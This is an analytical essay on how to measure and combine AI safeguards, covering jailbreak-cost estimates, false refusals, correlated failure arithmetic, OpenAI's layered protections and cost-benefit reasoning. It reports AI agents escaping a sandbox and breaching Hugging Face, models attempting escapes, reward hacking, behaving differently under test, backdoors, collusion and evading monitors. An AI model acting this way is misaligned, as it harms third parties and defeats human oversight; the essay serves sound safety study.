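The more a safeguard is used, the more failures we should expect, even when nobody is attacking it. If each use has a probability p of failure, the expected number of failures in n uses is n × p, whether or not the uses are independent. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its published report on the model, shows that the model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce about 1,500 escape attempts.

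The newspaper uses this kind of multiplication to explain an Axios report that AI companies and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models misbehaved. Small rates can produce totals that large, but this rate is a poor basis for the calculation. At 1.5 per cent, even 10,000 escape attempts would require more than 650,000 runs. Anthropic stressed that the rate comes from adversarial tests in which the model could not complete its task any other way, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower. The figure also measures how often the model tried to escape, not how often the sandbox failed to contain it, so it is more useful for assessing the hazard than the safeguard.

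Other features of a test could make the measured failure rate too low. Anthropic has found that its models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company thinks this may happen more often than researchers realise. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would fail more often in real use than in the laboratory.

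### The cost of finding a way through

Another measure of a safeguard is how much an attacker would have to spend to get past it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated this cost for four leading models as they stood in mid-July 2026. They did the work for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security.

The team searched for universal jailbreaks, defined as methods that get usable help with at least 75 per cent of the dangerous requests in one of five areas: biological weapons, chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

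Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each one on eight requests per area and kept it only if it worked on at least half. The remaining combinations then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests, and finally on at least 75 per cent of the full set of 72. An answer counted as a success only if three automated judges agreed that it complied with the request, was relevant, and contained enough of the harmful details the team was looking for.

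| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 is a statistical estimate of the least that an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend, not the amount the team spent on searches that found nothing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, also claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every area tested. That is hard to reconcile with the full report, which counts a jailbreak if it works in a single area and records no universal jailbreak for biology in the expert search on Grok 4.5.

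About 77 per cent of the expert's combinations worked on Grok, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. On Gemini, the rates were 46 and 2 per cent. The $58 and $278 therefore probably overstate what a skilled attacker would have to spend on prompts. They also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so Timm and colleagues recommend using the figures to compare models, not as actual prices.

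The two models where the search found no universal jailbreak seem much harder to break, since the same search succeeded repeatedly on the others, but they may still have one. If 0.3 per cent of the 100 million possible combinations worked on a model, there would be 300,000 working combinations, and 1,000 random draws would still miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time. The expert's 500 failed attempts make such a large number less likely, but they used the same set of techniques.

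The automated judges could also have missed some jailbreaks. When people checked 600 answers by hand, the judges had wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks but had missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to score 75 per cent, so one that worked on 80 per cent could have gone uncounted. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but don't think this changes the comparison between models.

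They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. These are often more powerful, and might succeed where a fixed list fails, but they are more complex and expensive. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after GPT-5's release, the researcher Xander Davies reported that every system tested had eventually been broken, although the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. Those models were older than the ones FAR.AI tested, and Timm and colleagues say the best safeguards have improved since but are still imperfect.

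A test that finds no failures is only as informative as the search for them. Redwood Research makes the same point about tests for misalignment, meaning goals in a model that its developers did not intend. Passing such a test is good evidence only if a misaligned model would probably have failed it.

Even an accurate measure of what it costs to break a safeguard leaves out what happens afterward. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and others can then use it at almost no cost. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the models' answers were accurate or would have helped someone build a weapon. A high cost on one model may only push attackers to a model that costs less to break. How much that matters depends on whether the second model is good enough for what they want to do.

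### Harmless requests refused

A developer can make a safeguard's failure rate as low as it likes by refusing more requests, so anyone judging the safeguard also needs its false alarm rate, which is how often it blocks harmless requests. Anthropic's November paper recommends measuring both, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes separate tests for harmful and harmless requests.

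A filter's miss rate and its rate of refusing harmless requests have to come from the same settings. Suppose a strict version of a filter misses 1 per cent of dangerous requests and refuses 5 per cent of harmless ones, while a looser version misses 10 per cent and refuses 0.1 per cent. A developer who advertised the 1 per cent miss rate together with the 0.1 per cent refusal rate would be misleading people, because neither version achieves both.

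Wrongful refusals can be hard to count accurately. In *Enmo Safety*, many apparent refusals of harmless tasks were statements that the model couldn't run the necessary tools. Counting these as refusals made the models look more cautious than they were.

Some requests are also hard to classify. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* describes a user who wanted help with a grant application for research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and escape the immune system. Anthropic blocked the request, although it said such work could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus. The block may have been a false alarm if the applicant was an honest virologist, but an attacker could have sent the same text. Test designers have to decide which answer is right in such cases, so any false alarm rate partly reflects their judgement. FAR.AI's outside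 experts had similar trouble with some requests about chemistry and explosives, which they thought could have legitimate uses.

Sometimes a refusal is harmful. Anthropic gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. This model would do very well on a test that counts refusals, but would leave someone in crisis without support or directions to human help. A better test would check whether the answer made harm more or less likely.

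The false alarm rate also counts all wrongful refusals equally. A student who gets no answer to a homework question can look it up elsewhere, while a vaccine researcher may lose weeks of work. This difference is becoming more important in biology. Anthropic says its older models couldn't meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, so their safeguards were mainly aimed at novices. It is no longer sure of this for its newest models and now restricts a wide range of biological research that could also be used to make weapons. These restrictions will probably stop more honest biologists, because they cover much more of their work.

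### Time to detect and repair a failure

The harm a failure does depends partly on how long it lasts. If people use a shared jailbreak 20 times a day, and the developer takes two days to notice and another day to fix it, they will use it 60 times. If the developer takes two months to notice, they will use it more than 1,200 times. A test before release would have given the safeguard the same score in both cases, because its weakness is the same.

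Learning about a failure may be harder than fixing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from a better reporting system. Still, if he and Barton-Cooper are right, developers could fix many failures sooner just by making them easier to report.

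A quick fix may also be too narrow, blocking one jailbreak but not close variants of it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because developers block them, so they built new versions on the same principles. Hundreds of these worked on Grok and Gemini. A developer who measures repair time should therefore count a jailbreak as fixed only when close variants fail too, and should check that the fix hasn't made the model refuse more harmless requests.

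A more basic flaw in the average time to detection is that it includes only the failures somebody detected. If a developer finds nine jailbreaks within two days each and never finds a tenth, its average will still be two days or less. Reports of misuse also leave out undetected cases. Anthropic's latest report covers cases it found between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company says it chose the most notable and novel ones. These cases show that its monitoring catches some serious misuse, but not what share it catches.

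Repair is also possible only while the developer controls the model. A developer that runs a closed model can fix it for every user at once. A developer that has published the weights can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. In either case, the developer can't take back an answer that a user has already saved. Fast detection and repair are therefore most useful against long projects that need the model's help repeatedly, and of little use when a single answer is enough to do the harm.

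## How to combine safeguards so that they do not fail together

Since every AI safeguard fails sometimes, developers use several at once and hope that one will stop what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. A nuclear power station, for example, has to run reliably, but its operators also need instruments that show when something is going wrong and an emergency plan in case they can't stop it. The amount of protection extra layers add depends largely on whether they fail for the same reasons.

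### Layers with holes

The psychologist James Reason pictured the protections against an accident as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. The holes in each slice represent the conditions under which that protection fails. An accident normally happens only if the holes line up, so that every protection fails at once.

Bengio and colleagues apply this picture to AI in their 2025 update. Their slices are training methods that limit bad behaviour, filters and other controls on the finished product, tools for tracking misuse after release, and society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They judge that all current techniques have flaws, but that combining them can give much stronger protection.

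Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, used to look mainly for one extremely dependable solution. Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that no single technique is likely to be dependable enough to prevent a catastrophe. They note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI now both appeal to defence in depth.

Layers back each other up only if each could stop the same harm, so it is easy to overcount them. A watermark, a hidden signal that marks content as AI-generated, may help someone trace a fake video, but it won't stop anyone from following instructions for a weapon. A developer that trains its model to refuse and adds a filter and a watermark therefore has only two layers against that harm.

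### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose a harm occurs only if every layer fails. If the layers fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is the product of their separate failure rates:

P(all fail) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1 per cent of the time with ten that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do. In that case, the ten together fail as often as any one of them, and ten times as often as the single 1 per cent technique.

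Real layers usually fall somewhere in between. Take three layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time, and suppose a fifth of each layer's failures come from one cause that disables all three. This is a common-cause failure. The shared cause occurs with probability c = 0.02. When it is absent, each layer still fails on its own with probability q, which has to be about 0.082 to keep the layer's total at 10 per cent. For n such layers,

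P(all fail) = c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

With three layers this gives about 2 per cent, which is roughly 20 times the 0.1 per cent for independent layers.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.000% |

Adding more layers of the same kind can never bring the chance that all layers fail below 2 per cent, because the shared cause makes every layer fail. If three layers have failed, there is a 97 per cent chance that the shared cause is responsible, in which case a fourth layer of the same kind will fail too.

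A developer with these three layers would do better to work on the shared cause. Making it half as likely would reduce the joint failure rate to about 1 per cent. So would adding a layer that the shared cause doesn't affect, even if that layer failed half the time. This is why Dung and Mai think researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others over one that fails less often but in the same conditions. They also suggest keeping some different methods in reserve, in case conditions change and the current ones stop working.

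Layers can also fail together without sharing any part, because some attackers are better than others. If one attacker in ten is an expert who beats each of three layers 82 per cent of the time, and the others beat each layer 2 per cent of the time, then each layer fails 10 per cent of the time on average. Even if the layers fail independently for any given attacker, all three fail against about 5.5 per cent of attackers, nearly all of them experts. Multiplying the average failure rates would wrongly give 0.1 per cent.

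The product rule also assumes that an attacker has to get past every layer in the same attempt. If a refusal reveals which layer produced it, the attacker can work on one layer at a time and keep whatever gets past it. If each try has a 10 per cent chance of getting past a layer, three layers would take around 30 attempts instead of around 1,000. Developers can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocks the request.

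### Which alignment techniques share their failures

Dung and Mai tried to find out how much the failures of real alignment techniques overlap. They chose seven techniques that aim to make the model itself safe:

- Human feedback: training on people's ratings of a model's answers.
- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its teacher.
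- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the result.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the patterns inside a model that go with a concept such as honesty, and change them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own.

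For each technique, they asked whether any of seven conditions would give it a non-negligible chance of failing. They answered by reasoning from published research and ran no experiments.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
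| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes misbehaviour in other areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a task is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
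| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven weaknesses. All three train a model on a judge's assessment of its answers, so they can fail if the judge can't tell a good answer from a bad one, or if the model behaves well only while it is being judged. Using all three would therefore give a developer little protection against the five weaknesses they share. They differ mainly in the risk of collusion, because an AI that rates another AI might cooperate with it, whereas human feedback doesn't depend on a second AI.

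The techniques with the most unusual weaknesses tend to require more work or produce less capable models. Iterated amplification needs a person to break up every task, and Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Companies in a race have little reason to adopt either. Debate and representation engineering look like the best practical pair, since the only weakness they clearly share is that good behaviour in training might not continue afterwards. But Dung and Mai know of no leading model trained with debate, and nobody has shown that the two techniques work well together.

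The table gives no probabilities, so nobody can use it to calculate a joint failure rate. Two techniques may be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail in different cases. Some of Dung and Mai's scores are also debatable. Their table rates iterated amplification as not vulnerable to faked good behaviour or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. They call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and it covers only a sample of techniques. It leaves out filters, monitoring and access controls, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the techniques in the table.

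There is some experimental evidence that safeguards can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) on a model with a backdoor that made it misbehave whenever a particular trigger appeared in its prompt. Human feedback, training on good examples and adversarial training together were not enough to remove the backdoor. All three methods failed to fix the same flaw, although the researchers had put it there on purpose.

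### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an 18 November post about the whole life of a model, sets out how the company combines training with other kinds of protection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes four layers: alignment, security and sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response when something looks wrong.

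OpenAI relies on different layers of safeguards as a model moves from research to use by its own employees and then to public release. The model has to pass a safety review before each move.

| Layer | Research | Use by employees | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Still uncertain, so OpenAI doesn't depend on it alone | Relied on more, after tests for evading restrictions | Relied on heavily, after further tests, some by outsiders |
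| Security and sandboxing | Main protection, with no live internet access during training | Relied on less, because the model can reach the internet and company systems | Relied on less than in research |
| Blocking safeguards | Not a main protection | Same filters against cyber and biological misuse as the public version | Filters, plus vetting for some powerful features |
| Monitoring and response | Main protection, with automatic stops | Covers all use of the most advanced models, especially for leaks of data | Includes later investigations across several accounts |

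The change in emphasis makes sense because a sealed environment suits a model in training, but a model that helps employees with the company's code has to see that code. Giving up the sealed environment also removes a layer of protection just when mistakes can do more harm. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI thinks internal use changes the risk greatly, because the model can then act directly on the systems the company uses to develop and run its products.

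Four layers of safeguards may amount to fewer in practice if one failure can weaken several of them. OpenAI tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a good way to find holes that a weaker tester would miss, but it works only if the models try their best. A model that wanted to escape later might hide a weakness it had found, so a failure of alignment could also undermine the test of the sandbox.

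Monitoring depends on alignment in a similar way. OpenAI measures how well monitors can detect misbehaviour in each model, but a model that had learned to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning could both pass alignment tests and evade the monitors.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI learned in July 2026 how much it had been relying on sandboxing. It was using AI agents to test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also attacked parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the attack as a by-product of the agents' attempts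 to solve the test.

The other layers were weak or missing. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity to measure what the models could do without them. Alignment didn't stop the agents either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses several causes, including reward hacking (finding an unintended way to score well) and difficult tasks that offered no safe way to give up. It also discusses how far the company's safeguards covered internal tests. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe.

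The sandbox had a common-cause weakness. The agents were meant to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but they could all reach one internal service with network access, which they used to exchange messages and later to get online. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) calls this a classic failure of isolation and points out that designers of modern sandboxes expect an eventual breakout and prepare for it. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that a test like this should have had no internet connection.

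There had also been warnings. Agents had used the same service to communicate in May, and in early July they damaged it badly enough to cause an outage. OpenAI began to treat the problem as a security incident the next day, but the break-in at Hugging Face still followed.

Turning off the filters was reasonable, since a test with the filters on would have measured the filters as well as the models. But it made the sandbox and the monitoring more important, and the test did not require weak monitoring. Confidence in the sandbox may have contributed to the weak monitoring, because people who believe an environment is sealed have less reason to watch what happens inside it.

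Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets. For two weeks, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also rebuilt its research systems with several barriers between the models and the internet, and extended its monitoring.

OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity through the new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. However, OpenAI had built the system after studying this incident, so the replay is weak evidence that the system would catch a different one.

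A real incident on 20 September was a better test. A model in training found a mistake in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the training job ran for another two and a half hours. Isolation had failed again, but this time monitoring caught the failure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent points.

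In November, OpenAI introduced a central stop mechanism called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that it works at the point where a model generates its output, so it doesn't depend on researchers building a stop button into their own code. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests for output, so its failure stops the work instead of leaving the models unprotected. It stops a job within 35 seconds of the decision to do so. That limit doesn't include the time taken to decide, and in September most of the delay came after a person had started looking at the alert.

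### How to check whether layers are independent

People checking whether safeguards are independent should start with one specific harm and list the safeguards that would all have to fail for it to happen. For each pair, they can then ask what single event would disable both. That event will probably involve shared models, data, staff, assumptions or incentives.

Shared models are the easiest common dependency to look for. OpenAI's monitoring uses other models to review a model's reasoning and actions. If the reviewer and the model under review are versions of the same system, they may have the same blind spots, or even collude. A developer can give the same transcripts to a reviewer built by another company and compare what each one misses. Safeguards can also depend on the same ordinary software, as with the shared service in July.

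Safeguards that look quite different can share a weakness if they are built from the same data. If engineers use one collection of known attacks to train both a model's refusals and its filter, both may miss an attack that isn't in the collection. Attackers can also sabotage the data. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when it receives certain prompts. A monitor trained on the same documents might have the same flaw. Developers can build the monitor from different data, and they can keep some attacks out of all training and use them only for tests.

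Several layers can fail together if they rely on the same people. One team might write the filter, choose its tests and decide whether the results are good enough. Or alerts from every layer might go to the same few people, who could be asleep or overloaded. A drill would reveal these dependencies better than an organisation chart, especially if it measured how long it took someone to stop the job, not just to open the alert.

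Shared assumptions are harder to spot because everyone may hold them. Many safety tests assume that a model will behave in real use as it does in the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways to check a model's behaviour: fixed tests, observation during training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke it into misbehaving. Observation in real use depends least on the assumption, so it is informative when its results differ from those of the tests. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave better when tested. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

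Incentives can weaken every layer of safeguards at once. A company in a hurry to release a model may shorten its tests, loosen its filters and ignore its alerts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth ahead of safety. The court has not yet ruled on the allegation, but any company that makes money from new models has this incentive. Anyone checking the safeguards should therefore ask whether a release can be delayed by someone who has nothing to gain from it going ahead.

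Outside assessors can help keep safeguards from failing together if they have enough access and can publish what they find. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November. One, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can report unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

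After looking for shared causes, testers can measure how often the layers fail together by running the same attempts against each layer separately and counting those that get past more than one. If two layers each miss 100 attempts out of 1,000, about 10 should get past both if the layers are independent. If 27 do, as in the example with a fifth of failures shared, the layers have something in common, and those 27 attempts are the best place to look for it.

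This kind of test can rule out only fairly common joint failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that all the layers fail together less than 0.1 per cent of the time, testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no joint failure. For Dung and Mai's figure of one in ten billion, they would need about 30 billion attempts. Nobody can run that many realistic attacks, so a developer who claims such a low rate is relying on an argument that the layers are independent.

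## How to decide whether an imperfect safeguard is worth building

A safeguard or set of safeguards is worth building if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost plus any harm it causes, such as wrongful refusals. The comparison is with the best available alternative, which might be another safeguard, a less capable product or doing nothing. A perfect safeguard counts as an alternative only if somebody can build one.

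### The test in numbers

Suppose a system has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a harm worth 1,000 units. The expected loss is 20 units a year. A filter that removes 40 per cent of the risk reduces that loss to 12 units. If the filter costs 3 units a year, the total is 15, so building it saves 5 units a year even though 60 per cent of the risk remains.

More generally, let p be the chance of the harm, L its size, r the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, C its cost and H the harm it causes. The safeguard is better than nothing if

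r × p × L > C + H.

For the filter, 8 is greater than 3, so it saves 5 units of harm a year. If its wrongful refusals did 2 units of harm a year, it would save only 3, and if they did more than 5, it would be worse than having no filter.

Here is the same filter beside some invented alternatives, leaving out side effects.

| Option | Yearly cost | Risk removed | Expected loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
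| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| Warning message | 1 | 20% | 16 | 17 |
| Ordinary filter | 3 | 40% | 12 | 15 |
| Strict filter | 9 | 75% | 5 | 14 |
| Perfect protection | 25 | 100% | 0 | 25 |

Perfect protection is the worst choice here, because it costs more than the harm it prevents. The strict filter is the best choice, because it costs 6 units more than the ordinary filter and prevents 7 more units of harm. A developer who only checked that the ordinary filter was better than doing nothing would miss this improvement.

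Nobody knows r this precisely for a real AI safeguard, but the decision may not require it. The ordinary filter is worth building if it removes more than 15 per cent of the risk (3 divided by 20), so people who disagree about whether it removes 30 or 60 per cent can still agree to build it. They have more reason to argue about p, the yearly chance of the harm. If p were 0.1 per cent, the expected loss would be only 1 unit, and no filter costing 3 could be worthwhile.

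Whether a safeguard is worth building also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer that would bear only a tenth of the harm gains 0.8 units from the ordinary filter and pays 3, so it has no financial reason to install the filter. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safer, and point out that a higher tax gives developers more reason to skip the safeguard. Their extreme case is a proposal to build only AI as capable as that of 2010, which would avoid most of the danger, but hardly anyone would follow it. In the filter example, if nine developers in ten would adopt the ordinary filter but only half the strict one, the ordinary filter would save more overall, at an average of 4.5 units per developer against 3.

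### When the harm moves elsewhere

Some attackers blocked by the filter will take their requests to another model. If a share d of the harm it blocks happens elsewhere, the filter prevents only 8 × (1 − d) units, which is less than its cost when d is above 62.5 per cent. The developer can't see this in its own records, which will still count 8 units of harm as prevented.

If every attacker moved to a weaker model and did half as much harm there, the filter would still prevent 4 units of harm, against its cost of 3. If those who moved could do 50 per cent more harm, the break-even point would fall to about 42 per cent of attackers moving. A large shift is not inevitable, since hijackings abroad fell after American airports began screening everyone, but switching chatbots is much easier than moving a hijacking to another country. A filter is therefore worth more when other developers have one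 too.

### Whether protected people take more chances

People who feel protected may take more risks, which is called risk compensation. In the example, the filter leaves 12 units of expected loss at the old level of exposure. If the filter leads people to use the system more, or for riskier jobs, and exposure rises by about 42 per cent, the remaining loss rises to 17 and the total is back to 20. If wrongful refusals add 2 units of harm, a 25 per cent rise in exposure is enough to bring the total back to 20.

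The best-known evidence comes from roads, and it is mixed. Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) used earlier trends to project how many Americans would have died on the roads without the safety rules of the 1960s. It found that the rules had not lowered the death rate, with some signs that a larger share of those killed were pedestrians. Projections like this can be wrong for many reasons unrelated to how people drive. Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?* (1994) offers more direct evidence from a Munich taxi company. Cabs with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cabs without them, and observers riding as passengers recorded riskier driving in the cabs with anti-lock brakes.

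Seat belts do not seem to make drivers more careless. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared belt use and deaths across American states over time and found no significant evidence of this effect. Belts reduced deaths overall, although by less than the government had assumed.

A plausible reason for the difference is that better brakes let a driver go faster and still stop in time, while a seat belt doesn't shorten the trip. If that is right, risk compensation should be strongest where people notice a safeguard and can gain by taking more risk. A sandbox around an AI agent fits this description, because a user who trusts the sandbox can give the agent more work. The road studies can't show how much more, but a developer could find out by comparing the permissions users grant with and without the sandbox.

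### False reassurance

A safeguard can also make people less watchful without anyone deciding to take a risk. "AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital tool made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One input during testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

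A tool that misses two thirds of cases might still help, but a fairly small loss of attention among the people using it can cancel the whole benefit. In an invented example, doctors working alone catch 80 of every 100 cases in time. If the tool independently catches a third of the 20 they miss, the total rises to about 87. But if the doctors trust the tool, become less attentive and catch only 70 themselves, the tool finds 10 of the remaining 30 and the total is back to 80.

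Organisations can be reassured in the same way. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI companies can run all their evaluations and attack exercises, follow all their policies, and still drift towards failure, because the pressures that cause the drift act through those same procedures. Its historical evidence is a pattern common to three technological disasters. This can show how organisations drift but not how often, because the comparison leaves out organisations that had the same habits and no disaster. The paper's argument is more a reason to check whether completed safety reviews ever change decisions than to do without reviews.

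Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a 2025 LessWrong post, that solving some safety problems may have little value or even do harm. Company leaders and politicians can understand some problems, which Dai calls legible, and are unlikely to allow a system's release while those remain unsolved. They may overlook other problems that are obscure or hard to understand. Solving a legible problem could therefore bring the release forward and leave less time to solve the others. Dai would prefer researchers to make the obscure problems easier to see.

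This is risk compensation by a whole industry, and it happens only if leaders wait for the legible problems to be solved. Several commenters doubt that they do. One points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok notoriously called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release their models regardless, solving a legible problem removes some risk without making the release any earlier. OpenAI's pauses after its agents escaped suggest that visible failures can delay work for weeks at least, so the effect Dai describes may sometimes occur. Dai also acknowledges the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may have to solve some of the legible problems first to learn how to solve the harder ones.

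### The climber who is certain to fall

Dai worries about overlooked problems. In "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" (2024; final version in *Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that a safety measure can make things worse even if it works exactly as intended.

Their example is a rock climber who is four feet off the ground and certain to fall at some point. She asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. If she falls now she may break a few bones, and if she falls later she may die, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk. The argument about AI has the same structure:

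1. We are sure that a safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If you expect an action to make things go worse, you shouldn't do it.

If all four claims are true, we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so an ordinary jailbreak doesn't count. For the argument to work, late failures need only be worse than early ones on average. The climber might fall from high up onto pillows or from low down onto spikes, as long as high falls are usually worse. The argument doesn't apply to most everyday precautions, such as locking your door, because they don't lead to a more powerful threat.

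Cappelen and colleagues consider replies from people they call optimists, mitigators and holists. Optimists think failure can be avoided. Cappelen and colleagues answer that fewer disasters are not enough, because a longer wait for the next one gives AI more time to become powerful. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt that it can, because every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and near-perfect safety takes precision that destruction doesn't. Even if AI helps safety keep pace on average, danger will sometimes outpace it for a while, and the later this happens, the more harm it can do.

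Mitigators want to limit the damage when a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues concede that fixing handles to a cliff "could be a great idea", because although the handles would help a climber get higher, she could also grab them on the way down. Their main objection is that mitigation may also change when failures happen. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 3 or year 7 does 29 on average. But they offer no evidence that mitigation usually spreads failures out like this.

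Holists consider what happens after the first disaster. If a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can protect only the village, protecting it makes the first successful attack fifteen times bigger. But it is obviously right to protect it, because that saves 2,000 people and harms nobody else. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that in real life the loss of the village might lead the town to defend itself. Other holists say that people learn from a serious first failure. The reply to them, that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb it is a bad idea on every climb, is weak because it assumes that one climb doesn't affect the next, which these holists deny. A further group thinks AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues consider far too speculative to rely on.

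In the LessWrong discussion *AI Safety a Climb to Armageddon*, a commenter objects that the paper overlooks a pause in AI development, the measure many campaigners want most. A pause is like telling the climber to stop, so the third premise doesn't hold for it. This objection limits the argument but doesn't refute it, and the paper mentions a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence. Another commenter admits that the argument applies to his own alignment proposals, but adds that companies seem to be rushing ahead without any promising method. If companies would move just as fast without a safeguard, withholding it achieves little.

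### If failure is not certain

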